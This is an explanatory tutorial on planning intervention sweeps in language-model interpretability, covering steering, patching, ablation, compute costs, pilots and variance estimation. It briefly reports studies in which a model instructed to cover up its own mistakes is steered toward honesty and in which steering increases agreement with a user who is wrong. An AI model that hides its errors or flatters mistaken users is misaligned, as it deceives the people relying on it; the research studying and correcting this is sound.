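# How to design sweeps of interventions on the internals of language models: dividing compute among layers, strengths, prompts and rollouts

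## What an intervention sweep is and why it is expensive

In an intervention sweep, researchers change a language model's internal activations while it runs, measure how the output changes, and repeat this over many settings. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that examines and alters the internal parts of neural networks to work out how they produce their outputs. Researchers use sweeps to find out which parts of a model matter for a behaviour such as flattery or dishonesty, and where and how strongly to intervene to increase or reduce it. They usually don't know the right place or strength beforehand, so they have to try many combinations, each on enough prompts and enough times per prompt to get a reliable result.

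### Layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to them. Researchers call the running total at each token the residual stream, and its value at one layer and token position an activation.

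*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream does no processing of its own but carries information between layers, which makes it a convenient place to intervene. A vector added at layer 20 passes to layers 21, 22 and so on, unless a later layer removes it.

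After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one token. To generate a longer response, the model appends that token to the text and runs another forward pass, repeating this for each new token.

### Three ways to intervene

Steering adds a vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer:

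h ← h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the steering vector and α is the strength, with zero meaning no intervention. A common recipe for v, and the one that Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, use, is to collect activations on responses that show a behaviour and on responses that don't, and subtract the second average from the first. For example, a researcher adds a "pirate" vector at layer 15 and the model's answers drift towards pirate talk. (Pirates were among the 50 targets that Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tried to steer towards.)

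Activation patching overwrites activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Copying the right activation from the first run into the second changes the second completion to "Paris". This takes three forward passes, one for each prompt and one with the copied activation.

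Ablation removes a component to test whether the model depends on it. The usual versions replace the component's output with zeros or with its average over a dataset (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*). A researcher might zero out one attention head and check whether the model still completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris".

Researchers use these names less consistently than this suggests. Cirillo and colleagues class the swap between two inputs as a third kind of ablation. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that some researchers count ablation as a form of patching, and that others use "patching" for something closer to steering. When two papers seem to disagree about what patching shows, it helps to check whether they used the same operation.

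### Why one setting is not enough

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt telling it to cover up its own mistakes, then steered it back towards honesty. At layer 26 and strength 4, the simplest steering method raised its honesty score from 24 to 75 out of 100. But they found that setting by sweeping all 80 layers, and steering worked poorly at the very early and very late ones. The choice of tokens also mattered, since adding the same vector at the same layer and strength to the response tokens alone raised the score to just 38.

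Results are just as sensitive to strength. Bas and Novak found that, for most behaviours, the target trait peaks at a low or moderate strength and then declines, while the text becomes less coherent throughout as strength increases. A team that tests only one strength can therefore miss a real effect because that strength is too low or too high.

Herbster and colleagues found that the best layers differ between model architectures, so each new model needs its own sweep. In their multiple-choice experiments, Hundia and colleagues tried 22 layers and 5 strengths, which makes 110 steered settings. They did this for five behaviours on three models, for a total of 1,650. The number of runs also multiplies in patching experiments, which typically range over layers, token positions and pairs of prompts.

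### An invented example

Suppose a team wants to know where a steering vector makes a model more likely to agree with a user who is plainly wrong. This example and its numbers are invented.

The team picks 12 layers and 5 non-zero strengths, which gives 60 combinations. Each combination, such as layer 20 at strength 4, is called a cell. The team writes 40 prompts and samples 10 complete responses, called rollouts, to each prompt in every cell. That makes 400 rollouts per cell and 24,000 steered rollouts in all, plus a zero-strength baseline shared by all 60 cells.

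A judge, which may be another language model or a fixed rule, then scores every rollout. Here the score is "yes" if the behaviour occurred and "no" if it didn't. The rate of "yes" is 0.20 in the baseline and 0.35 in a typical effective cell. The effect of the intervention is the average outcome with it minus the average outcome without it, over a stated population of prompts, so the effect in that cell is 0.15.

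The team can only estimate the 0.35 from the share of "yes" outcomes in a limited number of rollouts, and that share would differ a bit if the team ran everything again. It would differ because individual outcomes vary. Their variance is the average squared distance from their mean. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate p, the variance is p(1 − p), which here is 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23.

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it would approach with unlimited data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as the square root of p(1 − p)/n for n independent rollouts scored yes or no, where p is the proportion scored yes. With 400 rollouts and a rate of 0.35, the standard error is 0.024. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from about 0.30 to 0.40. If the team repeated the experiment many times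 and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

This interval is too narrow because the formula assumes 400 independent rollouts, while the team has ten rollouts from each of 40 prompts. Some prompts often produce the behaviour and others hardly ever do, so ten answers to one prompt carry less information than ten answers to ten prompts. The error comes from both between-prompt variance (how much the true effect differs from prompt to prompt) and within-prompt variance (how much repeated rollouts of the same prompt in the same cell differ). More rollouts on the same 40 prompts reduce the error from within-prompt variance but not from between-prompt variance.

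Even when average scores match, sets of questions can differ a lot in how much difficulty varies between questions and how much a model's results vary on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 notice from the US standards institute about statistical models for AI benchmarks, describes two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of language models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on any given question, but some questions were much harder than others. Questions about logical validity were more alike in difficulty, but the models were less consistent on each one. A team with the first kind of data should add more questions, while a team with the second kind gains more from repeating each question. The invented team would have to run a pilot to find out which kind it has.

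### What multiplies and what the team pays for once

The cost of a full sweep is a product:

cost = cells × prompts × rollouts × (generation cost + judging cost)

"Rollouts" here means rollouts per prompt in each cell, and the two terms in the bracket are the compute for one rollout. The factors in front of the bracket multiply that compute, and one of them, the number of cells, is itself a product. If the team goes from 12 layers to 24, the total compute doubles. If it also goes from 5 strengths to 10, the total is four times the original. Comparing steering on all tokens with steering on the response alone doubles it again, as would adding a second model.

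Some of the work is not part of this product. The team builds its steering vectors only once, and this takes little compute because a single pass over the training examples produces the activations for every layer. Herbster and colleagues built their honesty vectors from 50 scenarios, each with one honest and one dishonest response, which makes about a hundred responses compared with 24,000. The prompts and the judge's instructions also have to be written only once. The baseline grows with the number of prompts and rollouts but not with the number of cells. The same cell also need not be run twice. In the experiments behind *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), the software stored the result for every combination of layer, strength and random seed, so later searches could look up the scores of combinations that had already been tested.

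### A forward pass against a long, judged response

The size of the bracket depends mostly on what counts as the outcome. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the outcome is the probability of the next token, which can be measured with one forward pass and no judge. The measurement doesn't need repeating because, as Miller points out, using the probabilities themselves removes the randomness of sampling. If the invented team could use an outcome like that, its sweep would need 60 × 40 = 2,400 steered forward passes. With sampled responses of, say, 500 tokens each, it needs 24,000 × 500 = 12 million generation steps, and then it has to judge the responses.

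*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) divides the computation for a response into one pass over the prompt, which also stores intermediate results for reuse, and then one step for each new token. Each step takes less work than a fresh pass over the whole text. However, the model can process all the tokens of a prompt together but must generate new ones in sequence, which is very inefficient. *The Cost of Context* (2026) reports measurements of the energy use of vLLM, a popular engine for running language models. With a context of about 1,000 tokens, generating one token took roughly 850 times as much energy as processing one prompt token. At that rate, generating a 500-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt takes about 425 times as much energy as processing the prompt.

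The gap in prices is much smaller. According to *LatentRAG* (2026), OpenAI typically charges about six times as much for an output token as for an input token. Providers generate responses for many customers at once, which spreads the cost of each step and probably explains much of why the gap is smaller. A team should therefore measure the ratio on its own set-up before relying on anyone else's. By any of these figures, though, long responses are the main expense.

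Forward passes can still add up when there are many components to test. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that exact patching of every connection between components takes two forward passes per connection per input. For a network with 30,000 connections and 100 inputs, that is six million passes. Because this takes so much compute, they ran the exact calculation for only one task on GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards.

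It is harder to give a general figure for the compute that judging takes. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, a batch of 100 steered responses took four to five minutes to generate, and a fairly small language model judged them in about 30 seconds. At four minutes per batch, the invented sweep would take 16 hours of generation and 2 hours of judging, for one behaviour on one model. Herbster and colleagues, by contrast, capped responses at 1,024 tokens but allowed their judge, a large model set to reason at length, between 2,048 and 8,192 tokens per verdict. Judging a response that way can easily use more compute than generating it. The number of verdicts also matters. Bas and Novak made three judge calls per rollout, one each for the trait, coherence and relevance, although each call produced only a single token.

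*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses the number of generated tokens to estimate the total compute for a search, on the grounds that the judge has to process about as much text as the steered model produced. That works for a judge that gives a short verdict, but it would badly underestimate the compute for one that reasons first. It seems safer to count generation and judging separately, partly because a team can then reduce each on its own. In the steering experiments of *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), for example, the judge scored responses from only 113 of 310 combinations of model and layer.

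Before running the 24,000 rollouts in the invented sweep, whoever plans it has to decide what it should estimate, then run a pilot to find out where the variation comes from. With the pilot's results, they can choose how many new prompts, repeats and judge calls to use, and arrange to compare steered and unsteered runs on the same prompts and random numbers. Then they choose which layers and strengths to test, perhaps ruling some out with a measurement that takes little compute. They also decide whether to give noisier cells more rollouts and whether to search for the best cell in stages. Finally, they have to work out how to report the winning cell's effect without overstating it, since they picked that cell because its measured effect was high.

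## Deciding what the sweep has to estimate

The hypothetical team wants to know where its steering vector works, but that could mean several things. The team may want to map the effect across all 60 cells, to see at what depth the vector begins to work and when more strength stops helping. It may want to find only the best cell, because it plans to use that setting. It may also want to know whether the vector has any effect at all, or how it compares with another intervention, such as a vector built from different examples. The team can pursue any of these goals with 24,000 rollouts, but a way of dividing them that suits one goal can be a poor choice for another.

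### Four goals at one layer

Suppose a single layer has five strengths and 2,000 rollouts, and the true rates of agreement are 0.22, 0.27, 0.35, 0.33 and 0.21 from the weakest strength to the strongest, compared with 0.20 without steering. These rates are also invented, and we treat the rollouts as independent for now.

To map how the rate changes with strength, the team gives each strength 400 rollouts. Each rate then has a standard error between 0.020 and 0.024, which is small enough to show the rise and the fall but too large to identify the best strength reliably. The top two rates differ by 0.02, and the standard error of that difference is 0.033, so the wrong strength comes out ahead in more than a quarter of experiments.

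A team that only wants to find the best strength would do better to run 100 rollouts at each of the five strengths, then split the other 1,500 between the two that do best. Its estimates for the remaining three would be rough, with standard errors above 0.04. Choosing a strength with a rate of 0.33 over one with a rate of 0.35 would hardly matter to this team, but it would matter to someone who wants to publish which strength is best.

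To find out whether the vector does anything, the team could put all 2,000 rollouts into the middle strength, for a standard error of 0.011. This test is very sensitive if the team has guessed the right strength. If the team instead chose the strongest setting, where the effect is only 0.01, it might well conclude that the vector does nothing. Testing many cells avoids that risk but produces false positives. If none of the 60 cells had any effect and the team tested each at the usual 5% level, about three would still appear to have one.

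Comparing two interventions or two models tends to take the most compute, because each needs its own search. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered five Qwen3 models of increasing size towards concepts such as Paris. At a layer and strength picked by hand, the share of concepts that passed their tests was 0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, which made larger models look harder to steer. When they chose the layer and strength separately for each model, using concepts left out of the scoring, the shares were 0.71, 1.00, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.75. Using the same raw strength across models was also misleading, because it added a vector 12% as long as the activation in one model and 27% as long in another.

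A comparison at one shared cell may therefore measure little more than which side the cell suits. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) gave each of five steering methods the same grid search over the middle layers, then scored each method on the behaviour it targeted and on unintended changes in other behaviours. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) instead compares steering operations at settings that turn the activations equally far towards the concept.

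### An average over which prompts?

All four goals depend on the effect, which for cell c is

effect(c) = average over prompts x of [rate(x, c) − rate(x, 0)]

where rate(x, c) is how often the model shows the behaviour on prompt x in that cell, and rate(x, 0) is how often it does so without steering. The average runs over a population of prompts, and the number can change a lot with the population. Suppose the vector raises agreement by 0.05 when the user is wrong about arithmetic and by 0.25 when the user is wrong about history. With equal numbers of both, the effect is 0.15. If four prompts in five are about arithmetic, it is 0.09, for the same vector in the same cell. An average can also hide prompts that hardly respond. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of the prompts resisted steering at standard strengths.

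Statisticians distinguish fixed factors from random ones. The 12 layers are a fixed factor, because the team chose them on purpose and its conclusions concern those layers. The team may guess what happens at layer 22 from its results at layers 20 and 24, but its standard errors don't include the uncertainty in that guess. Prompts are usually a random factor, because the team is interested in these 40 only as examples of the many others that users might write.

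Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the full report behind the NIST notice, make the same distinction for benchmarks, between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy over the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of the latter need wider intervals, because a different draw of questions would have given a different score. NIST adds that two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider universe. Likewise, the invented team could show that steering works on its 40 prompts and still be unsure whether it works on similar prompts.

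The wider claim also requires prompts drawn from the population it covers. If the 40 prompts are all about geography, no formula will extend the result to medicine.

Some studies use a single prompt. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered a model towards or away from events that change relationships between characters, using the instruction "Write a long story" for every story. They compared 100 stories per condition, so their intervals cover the variation among stories from that prompt. They say that other prompts might give different results.

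The results of introspection experiments can depend heavily on the prompt's wording. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Anthropic's Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought", added a steering vector for a word such as "bread", and asked whether they detected anything. In this design the prompt is fixed and the injected words are the random factor. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, tried seven wordings on two open-weight models. Three produced no false alarms, but a version that left out the explanation and asked about anything unusual produced more false alarms and fewer detections. Using "Trial 30" as the trial number reliably led the model to report apples.

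Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, withdrew an interpretation for a similar reason. Steered models had reported injections in themselves more often than in another model, which an earlier version of the paper took as a sign of direct access to their own states. But the prompt asking about the other model was much longer. When the prompt asking about the model itself was equally long, reports at the early layers fell too.

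### Choosing the outcome

Measuring a token's probability takes little compute and can reveal small changes. Wu and colleagues, for example, measured how far the Paris vector raised the log-probability of Paris tokens relative to Tokyo tokens. However, an intervention can improve such a measure while making the text worse. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering* reports that a strength of 8 almost always shifted the gap between the model's raw scores for two answers, but the completions often became incoherent or went off topic.

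Steering can also have a strong effect in the middle layers that doesn't show up in the model's answers. Lederman and Mahowald looked at replies in which a steered model said it detected nothing, and decoded what the middle layers would have predicted. The ratio of "yes" to "no" in those layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in unsteered runs, but later layers brought it back down.

A yes-or-no measure of behaviour is closer to what most people want to know, but it loses differences of degree. Reluctant and effusive agreement with the user both count as "yes". A judge score keeps that difference, but its average is harder to interpret. When Herbster and colleagues raised an honesty score from 24 to 75, the change could in principle mean that every response became more honest or that about half became completely honest.

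The baseline also has to leave room for change. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, unsteered judge scores were close to zero, so steering downwards could barely lower them. Siu and colleagues had the opposite problem with bias, and attributed the small gains to models already doing well. With a baseline of 0.20, the invented team can see a large rise, but a fall of at most 0.20.

### Responses that fall apart

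Strong steering often produces garbled text, so whoever designs the sweep has to decide how to count it. Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's experiment on two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 words and many layers and strengths. A judge sorted the replies, and Lederman and Mahowald calculated every detection rate from the coherent ones only, including those that denied any ability to introspect. They excluded replies that were garbled, were off topic or brought in things absent from the question, reasoning that such replies carry no information about introspection.

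That is sensible if the question is whether a model can ever detect an injection while it is still able to answer, but it is risky for comparing cells, because the intervention itself changes which replies pass the filter. They kept strengths at which as few as 5% of replies were coherent at the worst layer. For Qwen, the reported detection rate ranges from 53.9% at layer 30 to 3.6% at layer 80, but coherence also varies by layer, so these percentages are based on different selections of replies.

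The invented example shows how large a bias can come from dropping incoherent replies. Suppose the unsteered model agrees with the user at a rate of 0.35 on half of the prompts and 0.05 on the other half, averaging 0.20. Suppose also that a vector has no influence on agreement but turns every reply to the second half into gibberish. The rate among coherent replies is then 0.35, so the vector appears to raise agreement by 0.15, exactly the effect the team hopes to see in an effective cell. Using the same prompts for the steered and unsteered runs doesn't help, because the filter removes half of them from the steered runs only.

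One remedy is to report the joint outcome, which is the share of all replies that are both coherent and show the behaviour. In this example it is 0.175, slightly below the baseline. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for it:

score = (1/n) × Σ M(r) × Q(r)

M(r) is 1 if reply r shows the behaviour, Q(r) is 1 if it is coherent, and n is the total number of replies, coherent or not. For an intervention meant to remove the behaviour, 1 − M(r) replaces M(r). Without Q(r) in that version, a vector that broke the model would get a perfect score, because gibberish doesn't show the behaviour.

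Other introspection studies already count incoherent replies as failures. Lindsey made coherence one of four conditions for success, and Macar and colleagues told their judge to mark incoherent replies "no". Jung and colleagues kept degenerate stories in their main outcome and scored a story with no events as zero.

A low score on the joint outcome can mean either that the vector failed or that it wrecked the text, so it seems best to report the score beside the share of coherent replies. Lederman and Mahowald publish coherence by layer and strength, so a reader can multiply it by the rate among coherent replies to recover the joint rate. A team can also give bounds by counting all incoherent replies first as "no" and then as "yes". If 5% of replies are incoherent and 40% of the rest show the behaviour, the rate lies between 0.38 and 0.43. If 95% are incoherent, the bounds are too wide for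 the cell to be useful for estimating the rate.

### What the controls isolate

Unsteered runs show how often the behaviour occurs anyway. Neither Lindsey's production Claude models nor the two models that Lederman and Mahowald used ever claimed to detect a thought when none had been injected. But the difference between steered and unsteered runs includes every effect of the vector, and some of that may be mere disturbance.

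A random vector of the same length shows how much of the effect any push of that size would produce. In recent studies, random vectors usually had much weaker effects than meaningful ones, but they did have some. At strength 2, concept vectors led Claude Opus 4.1 to detect and name the injected word in about 20% of trials. Random vectors had no effect until Lindsey made them as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and the model then detected them in 9 of 100 trials. Macar and colleagues found that removing the direction associated with refusals made five models better at telling injections from control trials, while removing a random direction mostly gave no improvement.

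In the story experiment, the random vector also lowered the share of relationship events at the second-highest strength. Compared with no steering, steering towards these events at that strength raised their share by 17.1 percentage points, and steering away lowered it by 24.4. Compared with the random vector, the rise is larger and the fall smaller, so the apparently stronger effect of steering away may come partly from general disturbance to the model. Jung and colleagues used only one random vector, and another might have behaved differently. The team needs to sample several random vectors, as it does with prompts.

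Researchers can randomise the location of an intervention as well as its direction. *COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) improved mathematical reasoning by steering a few selected attention heads, and found no reliable benefit from steering randomly chosen heads.

Asking an unrelated question while injecting the vector tests whether the vector simply makes the model say "yes". Lindsey injected the same concept vectors while asking other questions to which the model normally answers "no", and saw no increase in "yes". Lederman and Mahowald got similar results with 20 simple questions, with a few exceptions, such as steered Qwen claiming a special interest in fruits 22.7% of the time. They then tried a control closer to the real question, which still mentioned injected thoughts and 50% control trials but asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. At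 layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen said "yes" in 16.3% of coherent replies, and in a similar set-up it claimed to feel its hands 29% of the time. Both rates were below the detection rate in the same layers, so part of the effect remains, but the simple questions alone would have missed much of the bias toward "yes".

For the hypothetical team, a close control would be prompts in which the user states something true and asks whether it is false. A vector that promotes "yes" in general would raise the error rate on these prompts, but one that promotes agreement with the user's view should not.

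### The smallest effect worth detecting

Before it chooses sample sizes, the team has to decide how small an effect it would still care about. This depends on what the result is for, and a statistical formula can't supply it. Suppose a rise from 0.20 to 0.30 would matter to the team and anything less would not. The smallest effect worth detecting is then 0.10, and a common rule gives the precision it requires:

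required standard error = smallest effect / (1.96 + 0.84)

A 95% interval excludes zero only if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all experiments will miss that threshold by chance. If the effect is 0.84 standard errors larger, for a total of 2.8, 80% will pass it. An effect of 0.10 therefore requires a standard error of 0.036, and an effect of 0.05 requires 0.018, which takes about four times as much data.

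This target also makes a null result informative. An estimate of zero with a standard error of 0.036 would have an interval from −0.07 to 0.07, which excludes an effect of 0.10. Wu and colleagues got a less informative result when they tested whether steering gets stronger with model size. They estimated a slope of 0.31 per doubling, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.73, which, as they point out, doesn't rule out a moderate increase.

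The target applies to the quantity the team has chosen to estimate. In a comparison of two vectors, that is the difference between their effects. In a map, it is the effect in each cell. That effect is the rate with the intervention minus the baseline rate, so noise in both rates adds to its error. With 400 independent rollouts at a rate of 0.35 and 400 independent baseline rollouts at 0.20, the standard errors of the two rates are 0.024 and 0.020. The standard error of the effect is √(0.024² + 0.020²), or 0.031.

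The real standard error could be well above the target of 0.036, even though 400 rollouts appear to be enough to meet it, because they come from only 40 prompts. The team can't tell until it has measured how much results differ between prompts.

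## Running a pilot to find where the variation comes from

A pilot is a small first run to measure how much outcomes vary, and why. In the invented example, the team picks 6 of the 60 cells, spread over the layers and strengths, and adds the unsteered baseline. It runs all 40 prompts in each of these 7 conditions, with 4 rollouts per prompt. The total is 7 × 40 × 4 = 1,120 rollouts, less than 5% of the 24,000 planned for the main sweep.

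Statisticians call this design crossed, because every prompt appears in every cell. If each cell had its own prompts, the team couldn't tell a cell that works well from one that happened to get easy prompts.

### The parts of one outcome

The analysis starts from a model of a single score:

outcome = cell mean + prompt deviation + prompt-by-cell interaction + rollout noise + judge noise

The cell mean is the average score over the population of prompts, such as 0.35 in an effective cell. The prompt deviation is how far a prompt scores above or below average in every condition. For example, the model may agree more with a false claim about an obscure battle than with one about 2 + 2, whether or not the team steers it. The interaction is the remaining deviation specific to one prompt in one cell, as when the vector at layer 20 works on the claim about the battle but not on the one about 2 +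 2. Rollout noise comes from sampling the response, and judge noise is the variation in score when the judge scores the same response again.

Subtracting the baseline from a steered cell on the same prompts cancels the prompt deviations but not the interaction, so the between-prompt variance of the effect comes from the interaction.

To measure the interaction between prompt and condition, the team needs several rollouts per prompt in each condition. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, explains that with a single yes-or-no outcome, a prompt that responds unusually well to a condition can't be distinguished from a lucky draw. Adding more data with one outcome per combination doesn't help. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) used 14,400 essay scores but had only one per combination of conditions, so it couldn't separate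 the highest-order interaction from error.

If the judge scores each rollout once, its noise becomes part of the rollout noise. This does no harm as long as the main sweep also uses one verdict per rollout. To separate the two sources of noise, the team can run the judge twice on some of the pilot's responses. For yes-or-no verdicts, the judge's variance is half the rate at which the two verdicts differ, so if they differ on 6% of responses, the variance is 0.03.

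A judge that always gives the same verdict for the same wording of its instructions can also give different verdicts when the wording changes. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) simulates such a judge. Repeating its verdicts under the same wording gives a reliability of 1, the highest possible value, but scoring 210 responses under three wordings gives a reliability of 0.865 on average.

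### Estimating the parts

For each prompt in one steered cell, the team subtracts the share of "yes" among the four baseline rollouts from the share among the four steered rollouts. Suppose the 40 differences have a variance of 0.115. That variance overstates how much the true effect differs between prompts, because shares based on four rollouts would vary by chance even if the effect were the same for every prompt.

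The team can measure that scatter from the rollouts themselves. For each prompt and condition, it adds up the squared distances of the four outcomes from their average and divides by 3. (Dividing by 4 would give too low a figure, because outcomes lie closer to their own average than to the true rate.) Averaged over prompts, this gives a within-prompt variance of 0.12 in the baseline and 0.18 with steering. An average of four rollouts has a quarter of the variance of one, so

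between-prompt variance of the effect = 0.115 − 0.18/4 − 0.12/4 = 0.04

Without the correction, the estimate would be almost three times too high, and the team would think new prompts mattered more than they do. Adding prompts to the pilot doesn't remove this bias. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared pairs of models on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, with five answers per problem. The uncorrected estimates were off by about 70% even with 2,000 resampled problems.

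Rollout noise can be estimated more precisely from the variation between runs within each question than from the overall averages of repeated pilot runs, which discard most of the information. In a simulated example with 100 questions and five runs, Wang found that the variance of the estimate from overall averages was about 500 times that of the within-question estimate.

Analysis of variance applies the same idea to all seven conditions at once. It computes a mean square for each kind of spread, then solves for the variances that would produce them. Below, R is the variance of rollout noise (including judge noise), I is the variance of the interaction, and P is the variance of the prompt deviations.

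| Mean square | Spread that it measures | Expected value | Invented pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | Among the 4 rollouts of one prompt in one condition | R | 0.171 |
| Interaction | Among the averages for each prompt and condition, after removing overall differences between prompts and between conditions | R + 4I | 0.251 |
| Prompts | Among the prompts' averages over all 28 of their rollouts | R + 4I + 28P | 0.923 |

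The first value, 0.171, is the average of one 0.12 and six 0.18s. Subtracting neighbouring rows gives I = (0.251 − 0.171)/4 = 0.02 and P = (0.923 − 0.251)/28 = 0.024. An effect compares two conditions, each with its own interaction, so the effect's between-prompt variance is 2 × 0.02 = 0.04, the same as before.

That doubling is only correct if the interactions in different conditions are unrelated. If steering has little effect on the same prompts in all six cells, the cells resemble each other and only the baseline differs, so doubling gives a much too low figure. Calculating the corrected variance of the differences for each cell and then averaging the six results is safer.

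When some rollouts are missing, perhaps because the judge returned an unreadable verdict, the team can fit a mixed model, which estimates the same variances from incomplete data. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on ratings by language models, Kishore (2026) found that the two methods gave identical results to three decimal places on complete simulated data. Deleting 3% of the ratings at random changed no variance estimate by more than 0.001.

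Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which suit yes-or-no outcomes better because they work with log-odds. But the hypothetical team wants to estimate the difference between two rates, so it would have to convert the results back to rates before using them for planning.

### Predicting the error of another design

The method of planning from such estimates is called generalizability theory. Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced it in 1963 to study the reliability of measurements such as test scores. First, a generalizability study, or G-study, estimates how much variation each source contributes. A decision study, or D-study, then uses those estimates to predict the error of designs that nobody has run.

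For the effect in one cell, with n prompts and m rollouts per prompt in both the cell and the baseline, the prediction is

standard error² = 0.04/n + (0.18 + 0.12)/(n × m)

With the planned 40 prompts and 10 rollouts per prompt, the squared standard error is 0.00100 + 0.00075, so the standard error is 0.042. This misses the target of 0.036, which the plan seemed to meet when the team treated the rollouts as independent. With 40 prompts and the pilot's four rollouts per prompt, the standard error would be 0.054, so increasing the rollouts from four to 10 would lower it by only about a fifth.

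Kishore's tutorial shows that agreement between repeats can be misleading. It simulates three language models rating each of 120 short requests by language learners five times under each of four wordings of the same instructions. Repeated ratings by one model with one wording agree at 0.91 to 0.94, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the predicted reliability of a single rating is only 0.74 when other models and wordings count as equally acceptable. Five repeats raise it to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two models and two wordings raise it to 0.88. These variances are built into the simulation, so the figures illustrate the method but are not evidence of how real models behave.

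A precise estimate can still be biased. The simulated models also reward long answers more than the human raters do, and none of the reliability or agreement measures detects this. In a steering sweep, if the vector makes responses longer and the judge tends to score long responses as agreement, the measured effect will likewise include that bias, however many prompts and rollouts the team adds.

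### Where steering and patching results vary

Steering effects can differ a lot between prompts. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compares vectors built from several types of prompt. All of them shifted the average in the intended direction, but 29% to 43% of individual samples moved the opposite way. It measures the gap between the model's raw scores for two answers, which involves no sampling, so rollout noise can't explain the reversals.

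The invented pilot is milder than this. Its between-prompt variance of 0.04 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.20 around an average effect of 0.15. If the effects followed a bell curve, steering would reduce agreement on about 23% of prompts.

Behaviours also differ in how consistently they respond to steering, so a pilot for one behaviour may be a poor guide to another. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) studied 36 multiple-choice datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat and found that steering was more reliable when the differences between activations on positive and negative training examples pointed in similar directions.

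In patching experiments, the importance of a connection also varies from one input to the next. Méloux and colleagues calculated exact effects for the connections in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the mean. When they estimated the effects with edge attribution patching, which uses gradients and needs far fewer passes, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

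Averaging makes these numbers less of a concern. If the standard deviation is half the mean, 100 inputs give a standard error of 5% of the mean. The variation is a bigger problem when researchers use the averages to select a circuit, the small set of connections that they think carries out a task, because slight changes in the estimates can move connections near the cut-off in or out of the circuit.

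Méloux and colleagues tested how much this matters by drawing 100 new datasets from the original inputs, with replacement (bootstrap resampling), and looking for a circuit in each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections the circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap across three models and three tasks was 0.561. Two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72 at that level. They tentatively suggest requiring an average overlap above 0.8 to call a circuit stable.

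In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) agree that circuits are unstable but think different causes need different responses. They distinguish resampling, rephrasing and sample-wise variance.

Resampling variance is how much the circuit changes when researchers draw new inputs from the same distribution. Wu, Tonin and Cevher reduced it by improving the gradient estimate. They weighted each step between the two inputs being compared by how far the activation moves, whereas the standard method weights all steps equally. Circuits from different samples then overlapped at least as much as before, and often more, so some of the instability comes from estimation error rather than the model itself.

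They consider the variance that comes from rephrasing much harder to remove. For a GPT-2 small task that involved matching verbs to singular or plural nouns, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but barely overlapped between groups, so an average over both groups may describe a circuit that the model doesn't use for either one.

Sample-wise variance is the variation between inputs in how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. The usual score divides the mismatch by the size of the model's response to the change in input, so it becomes very large when that response is close to zero. One input scored as high as 20, where zero is perfect, even with a circuit found for that input alone. Wu, Tonin and Cevher consider this variation largely benign.

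That seems right for the score they studied, but the variation in individual connections, which Méloux and colleagues measured, could still matter. Their point does give the steering team a reason to use differences rather than ratios. If steering raises agreement on one prompt from 0.01 to 0.05, the ratio is 5, and a few prompts like that could dominate an average of ratios.

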